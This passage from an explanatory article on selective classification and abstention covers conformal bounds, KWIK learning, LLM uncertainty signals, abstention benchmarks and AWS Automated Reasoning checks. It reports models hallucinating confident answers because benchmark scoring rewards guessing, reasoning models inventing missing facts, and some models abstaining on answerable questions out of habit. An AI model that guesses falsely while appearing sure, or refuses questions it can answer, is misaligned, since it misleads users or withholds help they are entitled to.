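- 1 for a wrong answer
- 0 for a right answer
- α for an abstention, where α is the permitted error rate

The average loss is at most α exactly when the error rate among accepted cases is at most α. With a limit of 5%, the benefits classifier's 40 errors add 40 to the total loss and its 200 abstentions add 10. The total is 50 over 1,000 claims, an average of exactly 5%.

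Because this loss can rise with the threshold, the standard rule may fail badly. Angelopoulos adds a safety margin that depends on how far the chosen threshold moves when the designer removes one held-out case. On ImageNet, with 1,000 held-out images and a target accuracy of 90%, the estimated margin was only 0.6 percentage points. Adding it raised accuracy on accepted images from just under 90% to just over. Angelopoulos estimates the margin by repeatedly resampling the held-out cases, which worked in the experiments but lacks a proof for this use.

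One formula in the paper understates how far the error rate among accepted cases can exceed the target when the designer leaves out the margin. It limits the excess to the margin itself, but the margin is a share of all cases, so the excess among accepted cases could be the margin divided by coverage. At 50% coverage, a margin of 0.6 percentage points would allow an excess of 1.2 points.

*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) combines the two ideas. One threshold determines which cases to accept, and a second sets the size of the prediction set for those cases.

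### What the guarantees promise

| Method | What it limits | How the limit holds |
|---|---|---|
| Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure | Errors per accepted case | For all but a small share of held-out samples |
| Conformal prediction | Sets without the right label, per case received | On average over held-out samples and new cases |
| Standard conformal risk control | Loss per case received | On average over held-out samples and new cases |
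| Angelopoulos's extension | Errors per accepted case | On average, if the safety margin is large enough |

A guarantee that holds on average over held-out samples may not hold for the one sample the agency has. If that sample happened to make the classifier look more accurate than it is, the agency's threshold could be too low for as long as it stays in use.

None of these methods guarantees an error rate for a given person or group. The 40 errors among 800 accepted claims could include 20 among 80 seasonal workers, an error rate of 25%, and 20 among the other 720, a rate of 2.8%. The agency can compute a separate bound for seasonal workers, but the bound is loose when the group is small. Even with no errors in 80 claims, it would be about 3.7%.

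### Zero errors, at a price

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) shows how a classifier can avoid errors completely, rather than just keep the error rate low. The classifier keeps all the rules in a chosen class that fit all the training data, and answers only where those rules agree.

Suppose a classifier uses a class of rules that find misconduct at *k* or more missed shifts, with *k* between 1 and 10. In the training data, a worker with 3 missed shifts is labeled "no misconduct" and a worker with 6 is labeled "misconduct". The rules with *k* = 4, 5 and 6 fit both examples. These rules agree on workers with 2 or 7 missed shifts, so the classifier decides those cases, but it declines to decide cases with 4 or 5, where the rules disagree.

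This strategy never errs if the true rule is in the class and the data contain no noise. No other strategy that guarantees zero errors can answer more cases. The guarantee does not hold if either assumption is false. The strategy answers "misconduct" for the file with the mistyped 40 missed shifts, because all three rules agree on it.

With *m* training cases and *N* rules in the class, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

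coverage ≥ 1 − (0.693 · N + ln(1/δ)) / m

If there are fewer possible cases than rules, *N* is the number of possible cases. With 1,000 training cases and δ = 5%, the guaranteed coverage is 99% for ten rules and 30% for 1,000 rules. For 1,500 rules, no coverage is guaranteed.

When the class is infinite, coverage can drop to zero. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's example, the cases lie on two facing arcs and the class contains all straight lines. The lines that fit the training data agree only inside two polygons, whose corners are training cases on the arcs. A new case on either arc almost certainly falls outside both polygons, however large the training set is, so the classifier declines everything. The same strategy does have a useful coverage guarantee when the cases come from a mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions.

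Real outcomes are usually noisy, so in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener aimed to match the best rule in the class on the accepted cases, rather than make no errors. Even this weaker goal is computationally difficult, because it requires finding the rule with the fewest training errors.

### "I don't know" as a request for the answer

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, dropped the assumption that cases come from a fixed population. In their framework, cases arrive one at a time and an adversary may choose them. The learner must either answer accurately or return "I don't know", after which it observes the outcome. A single inaccurate answer makes the run a failure. The learner must keep both the probability of failure and the number of times it returns "I don't know" below set limits.

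In one example, a fight breaks out at a bar whenever a certain patron is present, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. The owner doesn't know who either person is. With ten patrons there are 90 possible pairs, and the learner predicts whether a fight will happen only when all the remaining pairs give the same prediction. Each time it says "I don't know", it observes the outcome and rules out at least one pair, so it says this at most 89 times. A learner that memorized the outcome for every possible group could say it 1,024 times.

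For other simple rules, the number of "I don't know" answers can be far larger. Suppose a claimant is eligible only if they meet every condition on an unknown list drawn from 40 candidates. A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can guess "ineligible" when in doubt and will be wrong at most 41 times. According to Li and colleagues, a learner that is not allowed to make mistakes can need on the order of 2²⁰ "I don't know" answers, about a million. The agency would have to refer each of those cases to a caseworker.

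The framework also assumes that the true rule is in the learner's class and that the learner sees an outcome after each "I don't know". *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011) relaxed the first assumption.

### Guarantees for arbitrary new cases

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, allowed the new cases to be completely different from the training data, but required the classifier to receive a batch of them, without labels, before deciding which to accept. It needs the batch because an adversary who finds one file that the classifier gets wrong can submit it thousands of times. Each copy looks ordinary on its own, so the classifier can detect the attack only from the number of copies in the batch.

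Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Search the class for another rule that agrees with the classifier on all the training data but disagrees with it on many of the new cases still accepted.
3. Reject every case on which the two disagree, and repeat until the search finds no such rule.

The true rule is in the class and agrees with the classifier on the training data. If it disagreed with the classifier on many accepted cases, the search would have continued. The classifier therefore makes few errors on the cases it accepts. This reasoning fails if the true rule changes, for instance because a legislature redefines misconduct.

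The guarantee requires a lot of data. Let *d* be the largest number of cases that rules in the class can label in every possible way, a measure of the class's flexibility. With *n* training cases and *n* new ones, the limit on errors is roughly √(2d · log₂(2n) / n). For *d* = 10, the limit is 17% with 10,000 cases of each kind and 2% with a million. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, no method can do much better.

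The error limit applies to all the cases in the batch, so the error rate among the accepted ones can be much higher. In a batch of 10,000, a 2% limit permits 200 errors. If Rejectron accepts only 1,000 cases, a fifth of its answers could be wrong.

The theory sets a fixed limit on rejections only for cases like the training data. For new cases, the limit rises by the distance between the training population and the new one, which is the share of one that would have to change to turn it into the other. If the populations do not overlap, the classifier may reject every new case. In *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026), the bound on errors is roughly a fixed error term divided by the permitted rejection rate on training-like cases. If that term is 0.1%, permitting 1% rejections gives a bound of 10%, and permitting 10% rejections gives a bound of 1%.

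Rejectron is also limited by computation, because it relies on finding the best-fitting rule in a class, which can be intractable even for simple classes. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that accepting or rejecting a whole batch is computationally equivalent to judging each case if nothing is known about the training population. For classes as basic as straight-line boundaries, both tasks are therefore at least as hard as a long-standing open problem in learning theory. There are two known ways around this. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives efficient methods for training data with a suitable structure. Klivans and colleagues instead let the learner obtain the labels of cases it chooses before it sees the new batch.

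### How a bound fails when the cases change

The bound of 2.3% in the first example assumes that future cases come from the same population as the 400 accepted ones. The bound can fail even if no individual claim becomes harder. If 90% of the accepted claims are routine, with an error rate of 0.5%, and 10% are seasonal, with a rate of 5.5%, the overall rate is 1%. If a large resort closes and seasonal claims grow to half of the total, the overall rate rises to 3%, above the bound, though the classifier's scores may look no different from before.

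A change in the law is worse, because the same file can then have a different correct answer. The file contains no sign of the change, so neither a confidence threshold nor a novelty filter will detect it.

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* says that classifiers whose selective-classification gap grows as the data change become "over-confidently wrong", and recommends combining them with a more robust ranking or a check for shift in the data. Missing evidence can have a similar effect. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that a threshold can control coverage smoothly without reflecting the model's knowledge once evidence is missing.

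Several recent methods update the guarantee as cases arrive. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) considers a stream of cases instead of a fixed population, with only partial feedback on the answers. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a method for decision systems built on language models, divides the stream into periods and receives a batch of labeled cases after some of them. It aims to keep the error on accepted cases below a limit in every period, and updates the model only if the update improves accuracy in the new period without reducing it in earlier ones. Such a method can correct a threshold only after labels arrive, so the first cases after a sudden change have little protection.

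*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) describes a system that monitors a moving window of recent cases. It requests labels for a random sample, computes an upper bound on wrong answers per case in the window, and divides that by the window's coverage to bound the error rate among accepted cases. An upper bound of 2% per case becomes 2.5% among accepted cases at 80% coverage and 10% at 20% coverage. The bound remains valid however often someone checks it, unlike an ordinary 95% bound, which would have 52 chances to be too low over 52 weekly checks.

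*Learning When to Stop* (2026), which studies systems that imitate an expert's actions, concludes that a guarantee under arbitrary change requires either assuming some structure or having the system decline to act in some situations.

### Signs that a bound has stopped holding

An agency that relies on a bound should look for these signs:

- **Too many errors in a fresh sample.** If the bound is 2.3% and an audit of 200 accepted claims finds 10 errors, the bound has probably failed. A true rate of 2.3% would produce that many errors only about once in 50 audits.
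- **A jump in coverage.** With 1,000 held-out claims and 1,000 new ones, a change of more than about four percentage points is unlikely to be chance. A rise deserves as much attention as a fall, because unfamiliar cases can receive very high scores.
- **New cases that are easy to recognize.** If a second classifier can tell recent claims from held-out ones, the two groups differ. The difference may be harmless, but the original calculation no longer covers it.
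- **Clusters of nearly identical cases.** These may come from an adversary, a software fault or a new kind of claim.
- **Scores that ignore missing evidence.** If testers delete a decisive fact from complete files and the classifier accepts as many as before, its confidence does not depend on that fact.
- **A known change in the law, the form, the population or the model.** The agency should recompute the bound without waiting for errors to accumulate.

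The first check requires labels for accepted claims, which the agency may not be collecting. Caseworkers decide the claims that the classifier declines, so those claims get reliable labels. Appeals add some labels for accepted claims, but claimants rarely appeal a decision in their favour. Unless caseworkers also review a random sample of accepted claims, the agency can collect thousands of new labels and still not know whether its bound holds.

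## Getting a language model to say it does not know

The bounds in the previous section assume that every case ends in one of a few labels, each with a score. A language model writes text instead. If a claimant asks how long they have to appeal, the model might write "20 days", "twenty days" or "within 20 days of the notice". These replies mean the same thing, but each has its own probability, so their combined probability can be close to 1 even when no single wording is very probable.

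Open text also makes abstentions harder to recognize. Wen and colleagues describe replies that decline to answer and then suggest what the answer might be. How researchers count such replies can greatly change the measured abstention rate. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of open models, two ways of coding one model's replies gave rates of 20% and 1%.

A benefits classifier chooses between "eligible" and "ineligible", and one of them is right. But people can ask a language model questions that have no answer, such as who won an election that never took place, and the model can still fluently name a winner. Wen and colleagues point out that a model's confidence in its response is a poor guide to whether the question is answerable.

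### Signals of uncertainty

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each. A designer can use the lowest token probability in an answer as its confidence score and withhold the answer if the score is below a threshold. This method requires the model to generate only one answer, but a low score may reflect uncertainty about the wording rather than the fact. Some developers also hide the probabilities, which is why *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) left OpenAI's reasoning models out of one experiment.

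Self-consistency measures how much a model's answers agree when it is asked the same question several times. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. Disagreement like this is a good sign that a model is guessing.

Comparing exact wordings would understate the agreement about the appeal deadline, so semantic entropy first groups the answers by meaning. If a share *pᵢ* of the answers falls into group *i*, the entropy in bits is

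H = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ

Suppose ten samples contain "20 days" four times, "twenty days" three times, "within 20 days of the notice" twice and "30 days" once. If software counts these as four different answers, the entropy is 1.85 bits, which suggests serious doubt. If it groups them by meaning, nine agree and one differs, so the entropy is 0.47 bits.

Both methods fail when a model makes the same mistake every time. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is one, but in ten independent trials the model answered "2" or "3", so at least five trials gave the same wrong number. Sampling also multiplies the computation needed for every answer.

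A designer can ask the model how confident it is, even when the developer exposes only text. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, cite evidence that, with the right prompt, these estimates become better calibrated as models grow. They also cite several studies in which stated confidence performed poorly or did not carry over to new tasks. The stated number may also have little effect on what the model does. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, two models appeared to apply a stated probability correctly in a separate check, but their abstention rates barely changed when the threshold in the prompt changed.

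A probe is a small classifier that predicts whether the model's answer will be right from its internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. Probes take little compute to run, but they require access to the model's internals and a set of graded answers to train on. A probe that reads only the question also cannot predict where the model's reasoning will go wrong.

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, compared several signals for deciding whether Qwen3-4B, a small open model, should solve a mathematics problem or delegate it to a stronger system. They scored each signal by macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms for each decision and averages the two results. A perfect score is 1.

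| Signal | What it requires | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best untrained method using only the question | No answer | 0.57 |
| Semantic entropy | Five answers | 0.75 |
| Lowest token probability | One answer | 0.76 |
| Self-consistency | Five answers | 0.78 |
| Model trained to assess itself | A short rationale before answering | 0.80 |

In a second comparison, a probe that read only the question scored 0.71 and the model trained to assess itself scored 0.85. On this evidence, sampling five answers adds little to the token probabilities of a single answer.

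However, Yang and colleagues counted a mathematics problem as solvable if the model solved it in at least one of five attempts. A problem that the model gets wrong four times out of five could therefore count as one it should attempt. An agency that shows claimants a single answer needs a stricter standard, which could change the ranking of the signals.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations (plausible but false statements) partly to pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer one person's birthday from other people's. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a model that has only been pretrained to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead, but they argue that incentives have kept this from happening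 reliably.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so a model does better on average by guessing, however unsure it is. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers who select models by such scores will tend to select models that guess.

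Their remedy is to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is the confidence that the tester wants a model to have before it answers. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*:

| Required confidence *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1 |
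| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.80 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 9 |

The paper lists a penalty of 2 for *t* = 0.75, but its formula gives 3. The rule is equivalent to Chow's, with *t* in place of 1 − *c*.

Kalai and colleagues want testers to add the penalty to mainstream benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if every other test rewards guessing. They also want the prompt to state the threshold *t*, so that a single model could do well at every value of *t*. Otherwise, a model that abstains often and one that rarely abstains would each score best under different penalties.

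Models may not follow a stated threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* tested open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on short factual questions. Adding a line to the prompt made them abstain more often but did not make their abstention follow *t*. The study did not include frontier models, which may do better. A developer who relies on a stated threshold should therefore vary it and check that the answers change to match.

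### The AA-Omniscience table

One widely used test already penalizes wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. Models answer without search or other tools and are told that abstaining is better than being wrong. A correct answer earns +1, a wrong one −1, and an abstention or partly correct answer 0. The net score is the average times 100.

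In the current table, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first at its "Max" setting, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The other figures follow by subtraction:

```
wrong answers       =  79 − 67   =  12% of all questions
non-correct replies =  100 − 79  =  21% of all questions
hallucination rate  =  12 / 21   ≈  57%
```

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all replies that are not fully correct, including abstentions and partly correct answers. Because the published figures are rounded, Fable 5.2's true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%, so more than half of these replies were wrong.

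Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of only 4% at its medium setting. Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, reported that it was the frontier model least likely to hallucinate. However, its net score is not among the top three, so it is no higher than the third-place score of 64. Because the model gives so few wrong answers, this implies an accuracy of at most about 66%. Fable 5.2 therefore answers many more questions correctly, but Gemini 4 Carbon is much more likely to abstain when it does not know the answer.

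Fable 5.2 comes first because the score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, which is the penalty for *t* = 0.50. If a model's chance of being right is *p*, answering scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, which is positive whenever *p* is above one half. A model with a 55% chance of being right therefore gains on average by answering, although it will be wrong 45% of the time.

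A heavier penalty could reverse the order. Suppose that a cautious model has 60% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 4%, so it gets 1.6% of all questions wrong. Rescoring the same answers gives:

| Penalty | Required confidence | Claude Fable 5.2 | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 67 | 58 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 43 | 55 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −29 | 46 |

Fable 5.2 might abstain more if the instructions stated the higher penalty, so the table shows the effect of the scoring rule and not how the model would behave under it.

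A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. A model that abstained on every question would have a rate of zero and a net score of zero. According to Jackson and colleagues, such a model would have ranked fourth of 36 in the 2025 test, where the best score was 4.8. The top score is now 67, a large improvement, especially as Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy.

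### Training a model to abstain

The simplest way to train a model to abstain is to collect questions it gets wrong, replace its answers with "I don't know" and fine-tune it on the result. A survey by Wen and colleagues reports that this can improve abstention but can also make a model refuse questions it could have answered. Reinforcement learning rewards outputs instead of supplying them, so it can directly change a model's incentive to guess. One method in the survey gives a higher reward for abstaining than for a wrong answer.

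Fine-tuning can also damage the ability the model is supposed to assess. Yang and colleagues trained six open models to choose between "solve" and "delegate" before attempting a problem. After fine-tuning on the correct choices alone, the models retained on average only 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science, so the choices they had learned no longer matched what they could do. Reinforcement learning, with +1 for a correct choice and −1 for an incorrect one, preserved almost all of their performance.

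Reinforcement learning also produced the most accurate choices in mathematics for all six models. Its advantage in science was smaller, and for the 14-billion-parameter model it did slightly worse than fine-tuning on choices with written reasons. The reward treats an unnecessary delegation and a failed attempt as equally bad, so it encourages the model to try whenever success seems more likely than not. An agency that worries more about wrong answers would need a larger penalty for failed attempts.

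A model can delegate the right number of problems and still choose the wrong ones. After one kind of fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics problems and was able to solve 81.8%, but only 79.0% of its choices between solving and delegating were right. It would have been right more often, on 81.8% of problems, if it had attempted them all. The version trained by reinforcement learning chose correctly on 87.8% of problems.

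A useful abstention would also tell the claimant what is missing, as a rule-based system can. *Abstain-R1* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a small model to follow its refusals with a clarification.

### Stopping partway through the reasoning

Many models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) check after every token whether the model will succeed. Checking only the question takes little computation, but it is often too early to tell, and waiting for the finished answer saves no computation.

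Their method works as follows:

1. Let the model attempt many problems with known answers, and record which attempts succeed.
2. Train a small probe to estimate, from the model's activations at any point in an attempt, the probability that its final answer will be right.
3. Choose a value *r* for abstaining, on a scale where a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0.
4. Stop and abstain as soon as the estimated probability falls below *r*.

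With *r* = 0.5, for example, the model might start a problem with a 60% chance of success, then make an algebra mistake that lowers the chance to 20%. The system would then stop without generating the rest of the attempt.

Davidov and colleagues tested two small models on OlympiadBench, a set of hard mathematics problems, with the threshold set so that the models abstained on 90% of them:

| Model | Accuracy without abstention | Accuracy on answered problems, best other method | Accuracy on answered problems, stopping midway |
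|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 43% | 75% | 91% |
| Phi-3 | 16% | 34% | 64% |

Ranking improves substantially, but coverage also falls substantially. Out of 100 problems, Qwen2.5 would answer ten and get about nine right. Without abstention it would solve 43, so abstaining loses about 34 correct answers. At this level of abstention, stopping midway saved 92% to 95% as much computation as abstaining based on the question alone would.

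The method's typical mistake is to stop an attempt that would have recovered. Davidov and colleagues proved that, with perfect estimates, being able to stop at any point is at least as good as checking at one fixed point, if attempts that look hopeless do not recover before that point. If a model often corrects its own errors, a later check may work better.

### Questions that have no answer

All of OlympiadBench's problems have solutions. *AbstentionBench* tests the opposite situation, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues sorted the datasets into six types:

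| Type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has an agreed answer | How many people will claim unemployment benefit in 2060? |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | Who is the current labour minister? |
| Subjective | The answer depends on a personal view | Is it better to retire at 60 or at 65? |
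| Underspecified context | A necessary fact is missing | How much of a 5 mg/kg medicine should I give my dog? |
| Underspecified intent | The question itself is unclear | When does the office open? |

The dismissed worker with no misconduct entry belongs to the fifth type. To create more questions of this type, the researchers took mathematics and science problems and deleted everything before the final question. A smaller language model then judged whether each reply was an abstention, and it agreed with human judges 88% of the time.

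Models abstained on nearly all the questions in one set of known unknowns, but on almost none of the unanswerable medical questions in the MediQ dataset. Increasing Llama's size from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and abstention on unanswerable questions fell by 24% on average. The reasoning models often invented the missing facts. When one of them was given longer to reason, its accuracy on answerable questions rose, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. The written reasoning often included expressions of doubt, even though the final answer was definite.

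This fits the incentive argument, because reasoning training usually rewards correct answers to problems that have one. In Tülu, a family of models with a published version from each stage of training, abstention also fell after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. But the direct comparison covers only two open models from early 2025, and results for OpenAI's o1 at different levels of reasoning effort were mixed. A system prompt describing when not to answer improved abstention in both standard and reasoning models, without many more unwarranted abstentions.

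Two later tables, Wizwand's *Abstention on AbstentionBench FreshQA* (2026) and Wizwand's *Abstention on AbstentionBench UMWP* (2026), cover newer models, though developers have since replaced these too. They give the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained:

| Model | Questions with outdated answers | Unanswerable mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 62% |
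| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 | 20% | 62% |

The tables also include an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama trained to abstain with a method called *TIAR* (2026). It abstained on 71% of the outdated questions, close to the best of the commercial models, and on 57% of the mathematics problems. The figures in the first column may be low partly because the labels are old. A question counts as outdated if its answer changed after a model's training ended, but a model trained later may have learned the new answer.

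### When the right option is missing

Medical researchers can create unanswerable questions simply by removing the correct option from a multiple-choice exam. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models this way on three sets of medical questions. They replaced the correct option with "None of the Above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". Choosing any of the three would avoid a wrong diagnosis.

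The wording of the safe option made a large difference. On difficult real cases with three wrong options, GPT-5.2, the newest model in the study, chose the safe option about 50% of the time when it was worded "None of the Above", 25% when it was "I don't know" and 20% when it was "I need assistance". Random selection among the four options would give 25%. When the researchers offered "None of the Above" and "I don't know" together, GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" in fewer than 1% of cases.

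"None of the Above" is a correct answer that a model can reach by ruling out the others, whereas "I don't know" expresses uncertainty. A model that is wrongly certain of a diagnosis will choose neither. Guo and colleagues also found that the gap between models' ability to choose the correct answer and their ability to reject wrong ones generally widened as models grew, so caution did not improve as much as exam results.

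In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) removed the correct option from multiple-choice medical questions, added "I abstain" as an option and described the choice as critical to patient safety. The models rarely abstained, even when the researchers hid the question and showed only the options. With the question hidden, the models had no information about the patient, so mistaken certainty about the patient can't explain why they still rarely abstained.

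Machcha and colleagues kept the correct option but deleted important details from the question. This changed the models' measured uncertainty much less than adding an option to abstain did. They measured uncertainty by the size of a conformal prediction set, so part of the increase may have come from having another option to include. Still, if a model's uncertainty depends more on the list of options than on missing symptoms, it is a poor guide to whether the model has enough information.

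Reasoning appears to help more when the correct option is missing than when a fact is missing. A model can rule out every listed option by reasoning, but it cannot work out a patient's missing test result that way. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* describes an earlier test by Bedi and colleagues, who replaced the correct medical option with one meaning that none of the others was right. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 36.8 percentage points, but that of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, fell by only 8.8. Guo and colleagues also found that step-by-step prompting improved abstention somewhat.

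Newer models do better at deciding which patients need further attention. *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026), a test by the clinical software company Cortico Health Technologies, used 900 synthetic patients. Claude Opus 5.5 missed 1.9% of the serious cases and escalated 27.7% of the benign ones. GPT-5.2 missed about as many, 2.0%, but escalated 40.4% of the benign cases. The models always had to suggest diagnoses, so the test measures caution about patients, not willingness to withhold an answer.

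The most recent test to remove correct options from multiple-choice questions suggests that frequent abstention can be largely a habit. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight recent models questions on Arctic science, with and without the correct option. When the correct option was present, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Some of those abstentions may have been justified, since a model can lack specialist knowledge. But replacing the correct option with a wrong one raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra. Astra abstained on about 74% of the questions without a correct option, but this is weak evidence of good judgment because it also abstained on 63% of the questions with one.

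## Checking a language model's conclusions with a logic solver

A language model can abstain often regardless of the evidence, because nothing forces it to base its abstentions on that evidence. A logic solver draws only the conclusions that its premises support. In the usual pipeline, a language model translates text into formulas, a solver works out what follows from them, and a model or a fixed template puts the result back into words. The language model does in minutes the translation that experts did by hand for early legal expert systems, but it can make mistakes when translating into logic and when translating back.

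### A rule about parental leave

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, sells such a pipeline under the name Automated Reasoning checks. A customer uploads a document such as a staff handbook, and the software extracts a policy made up of variables and rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* uses this rule as an example:

```
if isFullTime and tenureMonths > 12, then eligibleForParentalLeave
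```

Suppose an employee writes that they work full-time and have been with the company for 18 months, and asks whether they can take parental leave. A chatbot answers yes. Language models translate this exchange into two premises, isFullTime = true and tenureMonths = 18, and one claim, eligibleForParentalLeave = true. The result depends on whether the claim could be true, and whether it could be false, given the premises and the policy:

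| Could be true? | Could be false? | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Valid | Full-time, 18 months, "You are eligible" |
| No | Yes | Invalid | Full-time, 18 months, "You are not eligible" |
| Yes | Yes | Satisfiable | 18 months, hours not mentioned, "You are eligible" |
| No | No | Impossible | "I'm full-time and also part-time" |

"Satisfiable" is a withheld conclusion, though the word can sound like approval. The service returns it with two scenarios, one in which the claim is true and one in which it is false. In the third row, the claim can be false only if the employee works part-time, because the rule makes every full-time employee with 18 months' service eligible. The scenario in which the claim is false therefore shows which fact is missing, and the chatbot can ask about working hours.

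A result of "Impossible" also withholds a conclusion, because the premises contradict each other or the policy. An error in the policy can cause this. For example, if the policy states "eligibleForParentalLeave" without a condition, any message that mentions someone who is not eligible will produce this result.

The example rule also lacks a negative counterpart, the same fault that would keep the school bus waiting forever at the crossing. For a part-time employee, "You are eligible" and "You are not eligible" are both satisfiable because the rule does not exclude part-time staff. The company has to add a rule for everyone the first one does not cover, since more facts about the employee will not help.

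### Agreement among translators

The result "too complex" means that the input exceeded the service's processing limits, and "no translations" means that the policy has no variables for it. Several language models translate each message independently, and the confidence score is the share of them that produce equivalent translations. If the score is below the minimum the customer chose, the result is "translation ambiguous". AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckFinding* explains that an ambiguous translation makes it "unsound to continue with validity checking".

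Suppose the employee writes "2 years", and the policy describes tenureMonths only as how long the employee has worked. Four of five translators might record 24 months and the fifth 2 months, an agreement of 0.8. The 24-month version gets a definite result with a threshold of 0.7, but neither version does with a threshold of 0.9. This is a reject option applied before the logic solver, with the usual trade-off between coverage and accuracy. As with repeated samples from one model, agreement does not guarantee correctness. All the translators use the same variable descriptions, so a misleading description can produce the same mistake in all of them.

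An ambiguous translation calls for either a clearer description, such as an instruction to convert years to months, or a question about what the employee meant, while a satisfiable result calls for a new fact. Software that reads only the service's overall result can miss this distinction, because the service reports its worst individual finding as the overall result and ranks ambiguity as the worst. According to the documentation, a translation below the threshold produces an ambiguity finding even if another translation passes, so with the threshold at 0.7, the one dissenting translator would still make the overall result "ambiguous".

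### What the solver guarantees

The solver step is sound, meaning that its result follows from the policy if the translation is right. This guarantee doesn't cover the translation or any text the models left untranslated. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims they can hand in homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake, the service can return "valid" for the claim. It will probably list "fake doctor's note" as an untranslated premise, but software that checks only for a "valid" result will miss it.

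The guarantee also doesn't cover the extraction of the policy. Unlike a mistranslated message, which affects one answer, a mistranslated rule can affect every answer that depends on it. The service therefore scores how completely and accurately the policy represents the source document, and links each rule to the sentences that support it. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) introduces further tools for correcting policies and acknowledges that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer defined the policy.

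AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". This figure does not measure how many wrong responses the checker marks as valid, since a checker that approved everything would also detect every correct response.

Rewriting an answer can also undermine the check. When a response is satisfiable, AWS suggests, among other options, adding the information that would make it valid. A good rewrite would be "You are eligible if you work full-time." But because the service takes premises from answers as well as questions, it could also judge "You work full-time, so you are eligible" valid, even though the employee never mentioned working hours. A designer should accept facts about the employee only from the employee or the company's records.

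The service reports its findings and leaves the customer's software to act on them. A newer AWS product itself blocks an AI agent's tool calls if they violate a company's policies, according to *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026).

### How often translations are wrong

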